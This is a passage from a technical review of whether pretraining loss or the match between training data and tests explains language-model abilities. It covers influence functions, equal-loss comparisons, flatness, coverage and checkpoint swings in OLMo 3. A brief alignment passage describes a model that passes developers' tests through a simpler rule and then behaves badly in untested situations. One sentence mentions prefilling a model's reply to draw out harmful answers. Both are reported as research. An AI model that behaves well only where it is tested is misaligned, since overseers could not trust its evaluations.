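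The failures also depended on what the models were allowed to do. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six models on four of the five languages, in a workspace where they could edit files and run programs. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Metaprogramming Reflex* that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. In another post, Vaughan explains that the leading agents wrote Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code.

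This result counts against reading the earlier scores as proof that models can't work outside their training data. A defender of the match hypothesis can reply that GPT-5.4 succeeded by moving the work into Python, which is abundant in that data. But this reply is circular unless the defender specified beforehand that Python would count as a match.

### Rare words in familiar sentences

The ciphers and esoteric languages require a rare procedure, but a sentence with ordinary grammar can also be rare because of its words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) separated word rarity from grammar by rebuilding BLiMP, the grammar test used in the bracket experiments, with words from three frequency bands. Typical words in the lowest band were about 160 times rarer than those in the highest.

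The seven base models tested gave steadily lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but their accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence in a pair fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from the highest frequency band to the lowest. This drop was not consistently smaller in larger models. The larger model lost less accuracy than the smaller one in the Llama 3.1 family, but more in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 families.

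Most of the damage was in pairs that depend on knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive. Models need to have seen "loll" to know that nobody can be "lolled by" someone else. Agreement between words held up well, because a model can learn it from common words and apply it to rare ones. Content frequency therefore matters most for facts that a model has to learn word by word. (White and Arase took the frequencies from a general word list, so they only approximate those in each model's training data.)

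### From behaviour back to individual sentences

Counting requires researchers to decide in advance what to count. Influence functions avoid this by starting from a behaviour and estimating which training examples contributed most to it. If f measures the behaviour, removing example i from a training set of N examples should change f by approximately

(1/N) · qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example, q is the gradient of f, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. An example has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that also changes the behaviour. For a language model, H is far too large to invert exactly, so researchers approximate it. The result for a neural network does not directly predict what would happen if someone retrained it without the example.

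In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied influence functions to reasoning and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as solve an equation, as opposed to knowing the answer to one particular question. If they are right, researchers would learn little about a model's reasoning by searching a corpus for the answers to test questions.

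In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining. They trained five small models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked every sentence by its estimated influence on the models' preference for grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They then used hand-written rules to exclude direct examples of the phenomenon and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

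One of the phenomena concerns reflexive pronouns after a subject that contains a relative clause. A model should prefer "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence about "patients who can sell some couch", although "couch" is closer to the pronoun. One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a plural subject and a reflexive pronoun but no relative clause, so a search for the full construction would miss it.

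Dai and colleagues retrained each model without the 60,000 influential sentences, keeping its starting weights and the order of the remaining data the same. For comparison, they also retrained each model without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in every model. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but only 0.3 on others.

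The influential sentences shared structure with the tests. Where the researchers could measure this, the influential sentences met parts of the structural definition of a phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain their influence, because removing the sentences whose words best matched the test did less damage than removing the influential ones.

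This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training data, then tested the models on sentence pairs they had not used to choose what to remove. It supports the shared-computation version of the match hypothesis for grammar. Direct examples made up a median of 5.7% of the most influential sentences, so counting direct examples would have missed most of the relevant data.

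The largest losses need more caution because they mostly came from phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one where the original accuracy was 55% and guessing would score 50%. In such cases, removing sentences may only have shifted the models' preferences for the wording of the test. The models were also tiny, and the experiment did not vary their size. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work by Grosse and colleagues in which the influential data for larger models shared fewer words with the query. That would fit larger models relying more on shared structure, but retraining them to check would be extremely expensive.

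### Why small models now beat older large ones

Small language models now outperform much larger ones from a few years ago on many tests. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued in an August 2026 essay that this is largely because their training data is closer to the skills people test. He describes models as learning the features of a dataset in order, from common and simple to rare and complicated. A model trained on ordinary web text has to learn forum styles and celebrity gossip before it gets to advanced mathematics. If a developer fills the dataset with mathematics and code, those features become more common, and a smaller model can learn them.

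This is close to the theory of Huang and colleagues, but Millidge also uses the idea to explain much of the industry's recent progress. He adds that as models grow, getting better at predicting web text may help less and less with skills that rarely appear in it.

This is a practitioner's judgement, and he says that "a lot of this is vibes". He doesn't compare an old and a new model of equal size that differ only in their training data. He also credits better architectures, better optimisers and much longer training, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the data. If developers chose data that resembles the tests, a higher score may also partly reflect the choice of test.

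The largest models present the same difficulty, with even less information available. ARC-AGI-3 places models in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score under like-for-like conditions was 0.50% at the release in March 2026 and 62.7% in September. The models that set those scores differ in both training data and compute, and their developers have not disclosed enough about either to separate the effects. The improvement could therefore be due to the change in compute, as supporters of scale might argue, or to training on similar environments, as the match hypothesis would suggest.

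*PotARCin* (2026) cites reports that developers trained o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the series. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, so training on the older puzzles was not enough to do well on the newer test. Attributing the later rise in scores to data or compute would require comparing at least two models that differ in only one of them.

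## Models of equal loss trained on the same data

Suppose several models train on the same corpus and reach the same pretraining loss, one because it is large and another because it trained for longer. If even the narrow reading of the loss-sufficiency claim is true, they should do equally well on any task. Researchers can test this without deciding how to measure the structure of the data, because every model trains on the same data.

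### One curve for every size

Du and colleagues have the best evidence for the claim. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of English and Chinese text, for 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. The tests covered six kinds of task, each in both languages: recalling facts, choosing a plausible continuation, answering questions about a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, passing exams and solving school mathematics problems.

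On each of the 12 tests, all three models followed the same curve of score against training loss. The rank correlation between loss and score, which is −1 if every fall in loss comes with a rise in score, was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The weakest correlation was −0.804, on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with a falling loss. The overlap between sizes is better evidence, and it also appeared in a second experiment with 28 smaller models, of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. But these models barely did better than guessing on the two exam tests and the two mathematics tests, so the evidence for those four tests comes from the three long runs.

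In the long runs, scores on the same four tests stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. On MMLU, where each question has four options, accuracy stayed around 25% until then. Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from marking answers as simply right or wrong. On the two exam tests, it remained when they used continuous measures, such as the probability of the right choice. They proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. The value 2.2 applies only to their corpus and tokeniser.

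Du and colleagues found one exception when they read the losses and scores of Meta's LLaMA models off published graphs. Early in training, while its loss was above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing of the published curves might explain this, since it distorts the earliest points most, but the researchers had no intermediate checkpoints to test that explanation.

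The agreement between sizes fits the finding that size and architecture barely change loss-to-loss curves, which plot a model family's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. This agreement may not extend to rare tasks, since Du and colleagues used standard tests on material that is plentiful in web text. When Huang and colleagues mixed an invented task into a corpus at a very low rate, larger models did better on it than smaller ones with the same general loss.

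### Three ways to get equal loss and unequal transfer

Real models stop well above the entropy floor, so two models with the same loss may make different mistakes. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, removed most of the room for such differences by using artificial text with a known floor. Their models learned by masked prediction, filling in a hidden token using the text on both sides.

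They generated three corpora:

- One came from a probabilistic grammar, a set of random rules that build each sentence as a tree. Its floor is 3.196 nats. The test tasks, called A, B and C, were to identify symbols at certain places in the tree.
- One came from a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each step. Its floor is 3.758 nats, and the task was to identify one of the hidden states.
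- One came from OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Its floor is 1.865 nats. The tasks were two standard language tests, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question.

They trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million parameters on the grammar and OPT text, and LSTMs on the hidden Markov text. In most comparisons, they then froze the model and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the vectors the model computed for each sentence. The probe's accuracy indicates how much information useful for a new task is easy to extract from the model.

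Liu and colleagues compared models with nearly the same loss in three ways, and each time the models differed in their accuracy on new tasks. Training for longer kept raising accuracy after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9% on the grammar text, 4.5% on the hidden Markov text and 2.0% on the OPT text. For the third comparison, they added a second training objective designed to worsen performance on the new tasks without changing the loss. The table compares the resulting model with a normally trained one of the same architecture and size (235 million parameters) on the grammar text.

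| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B | Task C | Trace of Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% | 55.7% | 8.0 |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% | 50.2% | 19.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% | | |

The look-up table is an imaginary model that stores the exact probability of every possible token in every context. Liu and colleagues knew the true probabilities, so they could train a probe on them directly without building the model. By construction, the table has the lowest possible loss, yet the probe did worse on it than on either transformer. The tiny differences in loss therefore can't explain the ranking.

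This is consistent with the theorem that two models at the loss floor must behave alike on text from their training distribution. The models predict that text alike but differ in what further training can extract from them, which matters because developers nearly always train a language model further before releasing it. Larger models may have an unfair advantage in the size comparison, because their wider vectors give the probe more numbers to work with. That can't explain the other two gaps, where the architecture stayed the same.

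On the grammar and hidden Markov corpora, the text for the new tasks came from the same distribution as the pretraining text. Liu and colleagues also never compared models of equal loss trained on differently structured data. Their study is evidence against loss-sufficiency, but it doesn't test the match hypothesis. If anything, the advantage of larger models at equal loss favours scale.

### Flat and sharp solutions

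Liu and colleagues found that the better models had flatter solutions. If someone adds a little random noise to every parameter of a model at its minimum loss, the loss rises on average by about

½ · s² · Tr(H),

where s² is the variance of the noise. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace Tr(H) adds up the curvature along every parameter. A small trace means a flat solution. By this measure, the same noise would hurt the model with the spoiling objective about 2.4 times as much as the normal one. Across model sizes on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

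They also explain why training might find flat solutions. Even at the floor, individual batches still pull the parameters in different directions, because the text is partly random. The parameters keep jittering, and the jitter is largest along the most sharply curved directions. Liu and colleagues prove that, for very small learning rates, this produces a slow drift among the settings with minimal loss:

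dθ/dt = −¼ · ∇Tr(H)

The drift lowers the trace, so the model gets flatter while its loss stays constant. Larger models can become flatter still because a large transformer can imitate any smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas the experiments used a different optimiser, AdamW, so the theory makes the results plausible but does not fully explain them.

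A further proof shows that the flattest solution can transfer to a new task. Each training string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden. A network can recover the hidden bracket by counting the others, which takes two neurons, or by combining many random neurons that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions have zero loss, but only the first learns the counting needed for the new task, which is to give the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets in random strings, most of which are unbalanced. The flattest solution is the one that counts, so it needs only a new output layer. With n labelled examples, it gets every string right with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n), which is 99.9% for ten examples.

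### Equal loss on ordinary text

A similar gap also appears when the loss is above its minimum. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters on ordinary pretraining mixtures, using either a standard optimiser or their own. The losses were nearly the same, but at 3 billion parameters their optimiser raised accuracy by 15% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and by 4% on the programming test HumanEval. The loss on out-of-distribution text was only 0.012 lower with their optimiser.

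Their explanation is that a corpus combines K sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and each source has its own best parameter setting near the one that the model ends up with. Two models can have the same average loss even if these settings are close together in one and far apart in the other. In a simplified version where every loss is a quadratic bowl, the expected loss on a new task is

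training loss + (a/K) · σ²,

where a is the curvature of the bowls and σ² is the spread of the sources' best settings. Their optimiser reduces the spread by favouring updates on which the sources agree.

The formula assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the source tasks, so it already assumes a kind of match between them. Du and colleagues compared models that differed in size and training length, so a change of optimiser could still break the link between loss and ability.

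Extra training doesn't always help either, although it did in the experiments near the floor. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in its pretraining and trained them to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The longer-trained version presumably had the lower loss, so this isn't a comparison at equal loss, but if it did, choosing the model with the lower loss would have meant choosing the worse one.

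### Underspecification

The general problem is underspecification, meaning the training data do not single out one solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this limits what anyone can learn from a model's loss or test scores.

The log-odds that they take from singular learning theory are the difference between two solutions' free energies. After n training examples, a solution u has a free energy of approximately

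F(u) = n · ℓ(u) + λ(u) · log n,

where ℓ(u) is its loss and λ(u) its complexity, and the solution with the lowest free energy wins. λ is lower when a solution sits in a broader basin, which makes it a relative of flatness, though not the same quantity as the trace of the Hessian.

A simpler solution has the lower free energy at equal loss, and with few enough examples it can also have lower free energy than a more accurate solution. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 100. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as n/log n is below 100/0.01 = 10,000, which is the case up to about 117,000 examples. Beyond that, the complex solution has the lower free energy, because n grows much faster than log n.

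The theory describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment that fits it. Transformers learning regression from examples in a prompt first approached a simpler, general solution and later a more complex, memorised one.

They care about this because of AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Developers mostly approach it by choosing training data, such as examples of good answers or human judgements about which of two answers is better. But the intended behaviour may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a simpler rule gives the same result on nearly all the training examples. A model that learned the simpler rule could pass the developers' tests and then behave badly in a situation the tests did not include. According to the free-energy formula, this could happen even if the intended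 behaviour has the lowest possible loss, as long as the amount of data is finite.

They consider two objections. Trial and error might be enough, as it has been for most of machine learning so far, or the link between data and internal structure might be too complicated for anyone to understand. They reply to the first that engineers also built steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures began to cause fatal accidents. On the second, they point to progress in finding recognisable structure inside language models, but concede that the understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach. They make a case for research into how data shape generalisation, but don't estimate how often training would produce the dangerous kind of solution.

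### How an average hides a failure

Loss can also mislead because it is an average, even when models use the same internal algorithms. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking instead at response coverage, the probability a pretrained model places on good answers. If a good answer has a probability of one in a hundred, a hundred attempts will probably produce it, and reinforcement learning can then make it more common. Neither repeated sampling nor reinforcement learning is likely to find an answer with a probability of one in a billion.

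They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

where x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the source distribution π, and π̂ is the model. It is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely. It counts answers that the model misses, so a lower value is better. The logarithm of the same ratio, averaged over all answers, is the model's excess loss per answer. Loss therefore reports the average of these errors, while the coverage profile reports how many of them are very large.

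Suppose two models answer questions that each have one right answer, and both average 0.1 nats of excess loss per answer. The first has an excess loss of 0.1 nats on every question, so it gives each right answer a probability of e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. The second has no excess loss on 99% of questions and 10 nats on the remaining 1%, where it gives the right answer a probability of e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The table gives the chance of at least one right answer.

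| Attempts | Error spread evenly | Error concentrated, all questions | Error concentrated, the difficult 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 0.009% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.0% | 0.45% |

The second model is better overall on a single attempt, but the first overtakes it with two. On the difficult questions, the second model would need about 15,000 attempts to have an even chance of success. Its Cov₁₀₀ is 1%, while the first model's is zero. If the task somebody cares about is the difficult 1%, the first model can learn it from its own successes and the second almost certainly can't, although their losses are identical. This may be what happened in the reasoning experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where reinforcement learning brought no such gain on problems far too hard for the model.

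A low loss does put a limit on the damage. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that, for N of at least e,

Cov_N ≤ (excess loss per answer) / ln(N/e).

A model with an excess loss of 0.1 nats per answer can make at most 2.8% of answers a hundred times too unlikely. But this excess adds up over the tokens of an answer. The re-estimated scaling law puts Chinchilla about 0.15 nats per token above the floor, which comes to 15 nats for an answer of 100 tokens. At 15 nats the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

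Actual models do better than this limit suggests. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss grew in proportion to answer length, but the coverage profile did not. They prove that next-token training can achieve good coverage sooner than low excess loss. On the same kind of task, however, coverage sometimes got worse late in training while the loss kept improving, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one for repeated attempts.

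Nobody can measure the coverage profile directly for ordinary text, because that would require the true probabilities π. The theory also assumes that the training data contain good answers to the task at a reasonable rate. Under that assumption, the theory explains why loss is not enough, but the assumption is close to what the match hypothesis claims.

### Abrupt changes within one training run

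The most dramatic example comes from neighbouring checkpoints of a single model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 and two sizes of Apertus, another fully open model family. It appeared as a blog post in May 2026 and as a longer paper in September.

A model can continue each test prompt either by doing the task or by following a misleading pattern. In the "answer+1" test, the prompt contains 32 easy sums whose correct answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next sum might be 68 − 62, for which the correct answer is 6 but the pattern gives 33. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

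Similar swings appeared on other tests. In one, the examples swapped the labels for positive and negative film reviews, and the model had to keep to the swapped labels. In another, it read roughly 90 minor facts about an unnamed historical figure and had to answer further questions about that person. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo 3 could name one such figure about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the further questions moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

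Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they tested several ordinary explanations for it:

- Scores on ten common datasets stayed steady over the same checkpoints, so the tests weren't simply picking up noise that affects every score.
- The swings remained when they used the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, so the cause was not a strict scoring rule.
- The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as the Chinchilla analysis recommends for their size, so they were not undertrained. The text was also in random order, which rules out a planned change in the data.
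- One more training step, even with a very high learning rate, changed the answers by a negligible amount.
- Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but didn't remove them.

The single-step test is the weakest of these. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, gives a batch size of 8 million tokens for this model, so checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart are separated by about 2,500 steps. The test shows that the behaviour doesn't fluctuate from batch to batch, but the optimiser could still move back and forth over thousands of steps. The learning-rate schedule can't explain the collapse, since the rate was about 70% of its peak then and hardly changed between the three checkpoints.

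### Whether the losses were equal

The three checkpoints would be a very strong counterexample to loss-sufficiency if their losses were the same. Wen and colleagues describe the loss as stable but give no values for these checkpoints, and the developers' report shows the run's loss as a curve. The scaling law, with constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from another corpus, gives a rough estimate of the trend, a fall of about 0.0004 nats between 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens. Short-term fluctuations could be larger than that, and a brief jump in loss at 2.19 trillion would make the comparison invalid. The steady scores on common datasets make a big jump unlikely. The checkpoints are public, so anyone with enough computing power could settle the question by scoring all three on the same held-out text.

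If the losses turn out to be nearly equal, the result would be compatible with the curves of Du and colleagues. Their tests resemble the common datasets on which OLMo 3 was steady. The swings appeared on prompts that set a misleading pattern against the task, and such prompts are so rare in web text that failing all of them would barely change the average loss.

### Size, capacity and the choice of data

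Larger models followed the misleading patterns less often, but they still followed them on harder tests. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test throughout its training, whereas the larger OLMo 3 often succeeded but could suddenly fail. When Wen and colleagues plotted scores against training compute instead of the number of tokens, the larger models had no advantage.

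Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for general solutions share limited capacity with simpler circuits that formed early in training, and that the most recent training data determines which circuits prevail. They presented this effect of the data as fact in the May blog post, but only as a possibility in the abstract of the September paper. They did not identify the circuits. The image experiments of Singh and colleagues give the idea some support, because two strategies shared parts of one small network there.

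They found that a checkpoint's "mode" depended partly on the task and dataset. Its performance with reversed labels on one set of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 with its performance on another set, and almost none with its performance on reversed topic labels. The correlations were higher in larger models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* similarly reports that models move from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of data.

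Wen and colleagues also used the swings to test whether simple or flat solutions generalise better. For each of several complexity measures, they picked the network layer where it best predicted success across checkpoints. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, while picking the best layer for a random measure gave 0.4. The measures included one closely related to the trace of the Hessian and the gradient agreement that *Nexus* promotes. Some worked well on particular datasets, but none was reliable. Wen and colleagues calculated the measures on the test prompts, not the pretraining text, so this doesn't refute the earlier flatness result, but it counts against using flatness as a general substitute for loss.

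The differences between checkpoints persisted after further training. Using their tests, Wen and colleagues picked a good checkpoint of the larger OLMo 3 at 4.5 trillion tokens and a bad one at 4.9 trillion. After the same further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. They also gave both checkpoints general training that included some safety examples, then tried to get harmful answers by writing the first words of the model's reply. The earlier checkpoint resisted this better, scoring 53% against 21%.

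In a small final experiment, they continued pretraining one checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model on three selections from its own corpus. With a random selection, the model's score on the "answer+1" test kept swinging. With data that had favoured the misleading pattern in the original run, the model settled into following that pattern, and with data that had favoured arithmetic, it settled into doing the sums.

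This is direct evidence that the choice of data can change how a model of fixed size generalises, even within one corpus. But the experiment used only one test and one checkpoint, and Wen and colleagues call it preliminary. They also selected the data by its earlier effect on the same test, not by any property of the documents, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to measure in advance how well data match a test.

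## Models of equal loss trained on different data

The data selections that led OLMo 3 to one behaviour or another all came from a single corpus. Replacing the whole corpus is a harder test, and it bears on the broad reading of loss-sufficiency. For this test, researchers must measure every model's loss on the same text.

### Loss-to-loss curves

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six corpora, which ranged from filtered web pages to pure computer code. They also measured the models' losses on other texts and on the right answers to multiple-choice tests. When they plotted one loss against another for models trained on the same corpus, the points lay close to a curve called a shifted power law:

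L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is a model's loss on the yardstick and L_y is its loss on the target task. E_x is the lowest yardstick loss that training on this corpus could produce with unlimited parameters and data, so L_x − E_x is the excess that more scale could still remove. E_y is that ideal model's loss on the task. It depends on the training corpus as well as the task, since a model that predicts English perfectly may still predict code badly. K sets how much task loss corresponds to each nat of excess, and κ sets how the curve bends. If κ is 1, the curve is straight. If κ is above 1, each further cut in yardstick loss lowers task loss by less, and if κ is below 1, by more.

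For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, the fitted values are K = 0.93 and κ = 1.08 for HellaSwag, and K = 4.68 and κ = 0.36 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Cutting the excess from 1 nat to 0.5 lowers the loss on HellaSwag's right answers by 0.49 nats, and cutting the excess again to 0.25 lowers that loss by a further 0.23. On ARC-Easy the same two cuts lower the loss by 1.03 and 0.81 nats, so the second cut, though half the size of the first, lowers the loss by almost 80% as much. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such tasks lie in a rare part of the corpus that models fit only when they are large or late in training, which is consistent with the theory that models learn features in order of utility.

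Under the broad reading of loss-sufficiency, every corpus should produce the same curve. The table uses invented values to show what two different curves would mean.

| Corpus | E_x | K | κ | E_y | Task loss at L_x = 3.0 | Task loss at L_x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| B | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.38 | 2.81 |

At a yardstick loss of 3.0, the model trained on B has a task loss 0.38 nats higher than the model trained on A. Further training can make up for this, since a model trained on B does as well at a yardstick loss of 2.66 as one trained on A does at 3.0. But no model trained on B can get its task loss below 2.4, while models trained on A do so at a yardstick loss of about 2.37.

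The real fits contain a similar case on HellaSwag, where the estimated E_y is 2.12 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder, the corpus of code. According to the fits, FineWeb-Edu models reach 2.48 on HellaSwag at a training loss of about 2.39, which takes roughly a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. If these estimates are right, no model trained only on StarCoder, however large, would do better on HellaSwag than that fairly small FineWeb-Edu model. That would confirm the strong form of the match hypothesis for this task and corpus.

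However, the claim rests on an extrapolation to infinite scale. The curves did predict the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models that used about 20 times as much compute as any model in the fits. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that the floors are hard to estimate, and suspect that bad estimates often cause the curves' failures. They also used only one architecture and one training recipe, so they could not separate the corpus's effect on a curve's shape from the recipe's.

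### What moves the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of training data and scale. Several of them had worked on the filtered image sets for CLIP, and they borrowed the idea of effective robustness from that work, in which a change to training matters only if it moves models off the usual trend. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints. Their own models had up to about 420 million parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a version of The Pile (a mixture of web pages, academic papers, books and code) without its copyrighted parts. Half were Llama models, which are transformers, and half were Mamba models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. They also included public models with up to 20 billion parameters.

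They changed one factor at a time and measured the area between the resulting curve and the original. They reported loss in bits per byte of text, which makes losses comparable across tokenisers.

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training corpus | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokeniser | 0.01 |

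These areas cover yardstick losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte, and no model could reach the lower end of that range, so the areas are more useful as a ranking than as effect sizes. The ranking is clear, since curves from the same corpus were at most 0.03 apart and curves from different corpora were at least 0.17 apart.

However, some public models with 1.7 billion parameters did not lie on the curves for their corpora. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, which uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, but they did not test this. Removing duplicates from The Pile also shifted its curve slightly, so even a fairly small edit to a corpus can have a measurable effect.

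The next table shows how large the shift is by comparing the losses of three Mamba models, each with 421 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens of training. RefinedWeb is another web corpus, which none of the models trained on, and PIQA tests practical knowledge of everyday objects. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Training corpus | FineWeb-Edu text | RefinedWeb text | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
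|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.77 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.76 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 3.85 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |

The Pile and C4 models have the same architecture, tokeniser, number of parameters and amount of training, and practically the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, which neither of them trained on. Yet the C4 model is 0.29 nats better on HellaSwag and 0.41 better on PIQA, while the Pile model is 0.27 better on ARC-Easy and 0.53 better on MMLU. On RefinedWeb text, the models trained on FineWeb-Edu and The Pile have about the same loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model is better on all four tests. These pairs are close to the comparison that should show no difference if the broad reading is right.

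The Llama models give an idea of how large a gap must be to be meaningful. On HellaSwag, replacing Mamba with Llama changed the loss by at most 0.03, a tenth of the difference between the Pile and C4 models. Results on ARC-Easy are less consistent. The Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.73 there, 0.46 higher than the matching Mamba, although the two had identical losses on FineWeb-Edu. This difference is larger than the one between the Pile and C4 models. Results on MMLU are also erratic, since the FineWeb-Edu Mamba's loss dropped from 3.26 to 2.14 when its size increased from 368 million to 421 million parameters. HellaSwag is therefore better evidence than MMLU, although the gaps on MMLU are larger.

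Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that the corpus determines task loss at a given yardstick loss, but they did not measure how well any corpus matched any test. Each model may have done best on the tests that resemble its corpus. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, and its model did best on science and exam questions. The Pile has academic papers, and the ordinary web pages in C4 are full of household advice, which might explain the PIQA scores. These explanations were made after the scores were known, so a defender of the match hypothesis would still have to predict which corpus does best on which task.

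For a given corpus, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, but all the public models above 1.7 billion parameters had trained on versions of The Pile. The study therefore does not compare corpora using models larger than that, and cannot show whether the gaps between corpora close in much larger models.

The tests also measured the loss on right answers, not accuracy. The Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, while its loss on the right answers fell smoothly. To choose correctly, a model has to give the right answer more probability than the wrong ones, and familiarity with a test's style could raise the probability of every answer. Somewhat reassuringly, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the loss on right answers had roughly the same relationship to the error rate whichever corpus a model had trained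 on, though perhaps not at high losses on some tests, including HellaSwag.

### The choice of yardstick

Whether the Pile and C4 models have equal loss depends on the text used to measure it. The C4 model's loss is about half a nat lower on C4, and the Pile model's is 1.38 nats lower on The Pile. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of FineWeb-Edu for this measurement was arbitrary. When they used C4 instead, changing the training corpus still shifted the curves, and changing the other factors still hardly shifted them.

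The choice of text for measuring loss can change which training corpus looks better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes source code. They compared the models' scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models did better at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

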